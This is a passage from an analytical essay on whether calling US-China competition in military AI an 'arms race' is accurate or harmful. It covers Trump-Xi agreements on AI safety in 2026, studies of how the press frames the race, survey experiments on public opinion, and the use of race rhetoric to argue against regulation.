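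Their September summit in Washington produced more definite agreements. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents to each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Some observers compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose.

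The Trump administration also limited how far the talks could go. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Kania expected this obstacle to stop a ban, and here it also constrains talks, a more modest alternative.

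Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the meeting, he announced that the presidents had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI.

| Kania's suggestion in 2018 | Nearest result by November 2026 |
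|---|---|
| Talks on AI safety and operational risk | A regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| Testing standards for military AI | A planned exchange on testing advanced models, with no stated military standard |
| Fail-safes or "circuit breakers" that keep people in control | A reported agreement on human involvement, with no stated technical measure |
| Cooperation to keep military AI from non-state groups | No specific commitment |

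The agreement on military decisions would be the most important of these results, but its content is uncertain because Bessent described it in three different ways in one interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally that no major operation should begin without a human. The broadest version would apply even to one drone choosing a target, while the narrowest could allow thousands of drones to choose their own targets once a general had ordered the attack.

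The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes no military commitment, but reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xi may well have agreed to more in private, but a government can more easily deny a promise it hasn't publicly described. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

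Events therefore support Kania's view that rivals can find common ground on safety, though so far they have agreed mostly to talk. The arrangements are also bilateral, while her essay was about three powers, and the third has just blocked negotiations in Geneva. Another Trump–Xi meeting is due at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In her Defense One essay, Kania warned that states routinely broke the norms they had accepted for cyberspace, partly because nobody could hold them to account. The agreement on military AI will have the same weakness unless the two governments say what it covers and how each could tell whether the other was complying.

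## How the "arms race" label is used and whether it changes opinion

By 2020 Kania was complaining that talk of an arms race distracts people from the economic side of the rivalry. Others make the more serious charge that race talk makes AI itself more dangerous. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treat race rhetoric and an actual race as separate sources of risk. Either could lead developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. For example, a government might skip tests to keep up with a rival that it wrongly believes is racing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that the rhetoric reflects some real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing that it wants to lead.

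Scharre similarly argued in CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) that the "arms race" narrative misrepresents the risks of AI and adds new ones. He was less worried about any country falling behind than about all of them rushing out unsafe systems because they thought they were in a race. Alex Pascal and Tim Hwang called the framing "both wrong and counterproductive" in an article carried by the Carnegie Endowment (2019). They still wanted the US government to be realistic about China's military AI, and they recommended a mix of competition and cooperation.

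### The case for urgency

The opposing view is that a country in a competition needs to know it is in one. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by Trump that technological dominance is a "national security imperative" because America's competitors are racing to exploit AI. The plan's main reason, as quoted by Asia Times, is that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. On this view, the danger is falling behind, and a warning that leads to more investment is useful.

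Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, applied the same reasoning to the military. In a Department of War (2026) memorandum of 9 January, he wrote that AI would redefine military affairs over the next decade and that "this transformation is a race". According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, he thinks the United States already leads and must build on that lead. Both documents use the word "race" rather than "arms race" in these passages, though Hegseth is plainly describing a military race.

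Some evidence suggests that urgency brings in money. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while defence companies were warning officials about China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told the magazine that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". She meant this as a criticism, but her remark supports the other side's claim that the rhetoric works. The budget figures are weaker support, because AI was also improving quickly in those years and the Pentagon might have asked for more anyway.

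Hegseth's programme may also be an example of the corner-cutting that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he set up a team with authority to waive requirements not set by statute. He listed "test and evaluation" among the areas where the department now treats barriers as "operational risks". This could mean doing less testing or removing paperwork that delays it. It would support Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's hypothesis only if officials reduced testing because they believed they were in a race.

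### How the press and officials talk about it

The label can do harm through public debate only if people encounter it. CSET's *Mainframes* (2020) searched more than 4,000 English-language articles, published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019, for a "competition" frame, meaning any description of AI development as a race between two or more governments or companies. The researchers sorted each use by whether its purpose was to explain the world, motivate a change or criticise the frame itself.

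The number of articles using the "arms race" frame grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most uses were explanatory. Motivation and critique together made up a growing share of uses, and both were more common in Defense One, which runs opinion pieces, than in Reuters. Kania's essay appeared in Defense One during those years, so the sample probably includes it. In the United States, those who used the frame to motivate were most often from technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

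Readers didn't necessarily see less race talk as its share fell, because coverage of AI was expanding and the frame could still appear in more articles each year. The frame is also much broader than "arms race". It includes a "battle for talent" or a contest between two companies, so the study is mostly about AI-race talk in general.

In a follow-up, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, searched 7.9 million articles from 325 news sources in the United States, covering 2012 to 2020. (Imbrie is the same researcher who wrote with Kania about AI safety among great powers.) They found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI and compared four ways of describing it:

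| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition was the most common of the four frames, and its share again peaked in 2015 before levelling out. Imbrie and colleagues conclude that general news outlets had "converged" on it. That seems too strong, since about one AI article in 75 used this frame and more than 95% used none of the four. But their method probably missed many cases. It counted an article only if a term such as "arms race", "rivalry" or "Sputnik" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so it could easily miss a long article about Chinese and American military AI.

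Of the 1,702 uses, 380 (22%) came from PR Newswire, which distributes company press releases. Many of these presumably described companies competing for customers, which has little to do with Kania's subject. Both CSET studies end before ChatGPT and DeepSeek were released, so they can't show how common the frame is now.

Talk of an AI race also differs between countries. Nguyen and Hekman's *A 'New Arms Race'?* (2022) compared 3,055 news texts from the Washington Post and the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, using manual coding and automated searches for names and terms. Both papers described AI as versatile and full of potential, but they treated its risks and conflicts differently. The Washington Post was more critical of the technology, while the South China Morning Post presented it as a source of economic growth and global influence. Because the study used only one newspaper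 from each side, these differences could come from the newsrooms as much as from the countries.

*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares discussion of DeepSeek in US government texts, Chinese state media, the American forum Reddit and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu in the months after the company released its R1 model. DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia's H800, a chip built to reduced specifications so that Nvidia could sell it in China under US export controls. American officials treated the model's success as a sign that the controls were leaking, and Chinese state media treated it as proof that they had failed. Reddit users connected the chip with Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but noted that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

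Liu and Widder use this case to argue that officials cite a race to justify spending and restrictions, then point to the results as proof of the race. In their example, export controls led to the H800, a Chinese company did well with it, and American officials took this as a reason for tighter controls. The sequence fits their theory, but it also fits a simpler account in which officials wanted to slow China down, saw that they hadn't, and tried harder. The comparison does show that official talk of a race is a poor guide to what interested members of the public are thinking about, at least among the unrepresentative groups who post on Reddit and Zhihu.

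### What the opinion studies tested

To test whether the label changes opinion, researchers would need to give similar people the same facts, call the situation an "arms race" for a random half of them, and compare the answers. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe came closest to this in an experiment they describe in the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They surveyed 2,000 American adults, whom the polling company YouGov matched and weighted to resemble the population.

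Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. A second group read a nationalist message that the government should invest heavily to stay ahead. A third read that a race could cause catastrophic accidents, with Elon Musk warning of a third world war. The fourth group read the same paragraph about accidents, but with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about the dangers of AI and its potential to do good. Respondents then rated two statements, one in favour of more investment in military AI and the other in favour of cooperation with China. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* gives the answers, which come to the following when one adds strong and moderate opinions together:

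| Text after the shared opening | Agree with more military AI | Disagree with more military AI | Agree with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| Risks of an arms race (Musk) | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common humanity (Hawking) | 50% | 13% | 51% |

Zhang and Dafoe report that the message with Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%" and that the other messages had little effect. The 27% matches the relative fall in the average score, where answers ran from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement and "don't know" counted as the overall average. By that method, the control group scored about 0.61 and the Musk group about 0.45. The table shows that the share who agreed fell by only three percentage points.

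A percentage fall on such a scale depends on the number the scale starts from. If the same answers were numbered from 1 to 5, the averages would be about 3.61 and 3.45, a fall of less than 5%. The effect is easier to judge as a fall of 0.17 points on a scale four points long. The shift is small, and most of it came from people becoming more opposed or less strongly in favour, not from a large group changing sides.

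Even this small effect is slightly doubtful. The Hawking group read the same paragraph about accidents, and its support for military investment didn't fall. Perhaps Musk's mention of world war made the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending offset the warning, but the result could also be chance. Three messages and two statements made six comparisons, and if no message had any effect, six independent tests at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance (Center for the Governance of AI, 2019), which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result but doesn't remove this problem.

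The experiment doesn't test the effect of the label itself, because the control group had also read that an arms race was beginning, and the statement about military investment mentioned the arms race again. If the phrase made everyone more hawkish or more frightened, the comparison between groups would not detect it. The survey could have varied the label, as it varied the terms in another question, which asked whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* reports that the choice of term in that question made no difference.

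The experiment tests what further messages can add once an audience has already heard talk of an AI race. The nationalist message quoted a leaked memo about China "winning the AI arms race" but did not raise support for military AI. The only message that changed opinion on military AI used the idea of an arms race as a warning, as the 2015 open letter had. People can therefore use the phrase to argue for or against military AI, which makes it hard to say that it is harmful in itself.

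Support for an arms build-up was also almost unrelated to support for cooperation (correlation −0.05), so people who wanted more military AI were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation with China. Kania wanted both competition and practical cooperation, so her position was closer to ordinary opinion than the argument among specialists might suggest.

The other opinion studies are polls without randomised messages. In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group focused on technological competition, surveyed 3,128 American adults. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% when the question included the premise that another country was developing them.

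This change is much larger than any in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, and it resembles the security dilemma, since people wanted weapons because a rival might have them. But the second question described a new situation rather than renaming the same one, and it is reasonable to want different policies when the facts are different. The poll suggests that people respond to what they believe a rival is doing, so a false claim about a rival's weapons could be more dangerous than the word "race".

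RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 people. Of these, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10, and the same percentage rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. People who knew more about AI rated American leadership as more important but were no more or less worried about China. RAND takes this to mean that concern about China comes from views of the wider rivalry rather than fears about AI. If so, a less alarming name for AI competition might do little to reduce that concern.

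A year later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reported that 43% of the 3,488 adults surveyed in June called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead, and another 34% called it somewhat important. These results don't show that enthusiasm has declined since RAND's survey, though it appears lower, because Pew used verbal categories and RAND used numbers. The differences within Pew's sample are clearer. Among Republicans, 54% chose the top two categories, compared with 34% of Democrats, and people aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely to choose them as those under 30.

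Pew also found that 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Zhang and Dafoe's survey had found a similar pattern years earlier, with 53% rating China's AI research above average or the best in the world and 46% saying the same of America's. People who already think their country is behind may be more receptive to talk of a race, or such talk may be the reason they think so, and a single survey can't show which.

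### Race talk as an argument against regulation

Race talk could also affect policy without changing public opinion, if lobbyists and politicians use it on each other. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that it has become a standard argument against safety rules. The argument rests on a belief he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", that a country must give up oversight to win and can deal with the risks afterwards. He thinks giving up oversight won't help a country win, because rivals quickly copy any lead and well-designed rules need not slow companies down.

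Abiri gives many examples. Ted Cruz said when announcing a Senate hearing in 2025 that the United States had to out-innovate China to beat it, not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the White House that state laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models. Such arguments predate ChatGPT. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his Senate testimony in April 2018, about a week before Kania's essay, included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Transformer also describes a 2024 campaign against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

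This shows that companies and politicians use the argument, but it is harder to show that the argument works. Companies would oppose costly rules even if China were not a competitor, and might pick whichever argument sounds most patriotic. The argument also does not always succeed. Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI warned of losing the "AI arms race". The House of Representatives passed the moratorium in May 2025, but it did not become law.

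People have also used the same story to argue for opposite policies. The Biden administration used it to justify restricting China's access to advanced chips, which is a form of regulation, and Anthropic has called for tighter controls. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Believing in the race seems to settle very little about what to do, so officials' other interests and assumptions must explain much of what they choose.

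Abiri finds a similar pattern in China, though he acknowledges that the evidence is more circumstantial because the government deliberates in private. In 2023 it dropped a plan to require licences for all generative AI services before release. But it kept security assessments and strict content controls, so competition with America did not lead to anything like full deregulation.

There is also a little testimony about how race rhetoric affects cooperation. Sacks told Transformer that she was in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan, and that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it illustrates how critics think race talk harms cooperation. The rhetoric did not prevent governments from talking,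 since the administration that published the plan agreed to a dialogue with Beijing in September 2026. We can't know whether the talks would have started sooner or gone further without it.

### Whether a broader account also feeds the race

Most critics of the label assume that a more accurate description would make the competition less dangerous. The Intercept (2019) disputed this in an attack on what it called "AI nationalism". It criticized Justin Sherman of New America, who had argued that "arms race" was the wrong frame but that AI development still mattered a great deal. In The Intercept's view, such moderate critics only add more things to race for, such as AI that detects cancer, and never ask why America should want to win. It argued that careful development needs a slower pace, even if that means coming second.

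The article also criticised Kania for comments she had made to Politico, rather than for her Defense One essay. She had said that the Chinese city of Tianjin alone planned to spend $16 billion on AI, and that US government investment was lower "by an order of magnitude". The Intercept replied that it was becoming hard to go anywhere in Tianjin without being watched, so being outspent by the city "sounds more than fine".

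The objection does apply to the part of her essay about national competitiveness. An official could accept all of it and conclude that the country must race in universities and factories as well as in weapons. This worry is more than theoretical, because the Action Plan already treats AI as more than an arms race. It promises prosperity and "human flourishing" along with national security, and it aims to win in all three areas.

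Kania's text supports only a partial reply. The basic research and training she recommends are long-term investments that don't require anyone to release an untested system. Her view that both countries can gain from research exchanges is also hard to reconcile with a contest that only one can win. Her proposals for testing standards and fail-safes would slow the deployment of military AI where it matters most, and she ends by calling for immediate work on the risks. A reader who took only her advice about competitiveness would ignore about a third of the essay.

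Kania doesn't answer The Intercept's more basic question of whether countries should be trying to get ahead in this technology at all. She takes the rivalry as given and considers how to make it safer. That choice is defensible for someone who thinks no major military will hold back, but her essay offers little to a reader who would accept second place in exchange for more time.
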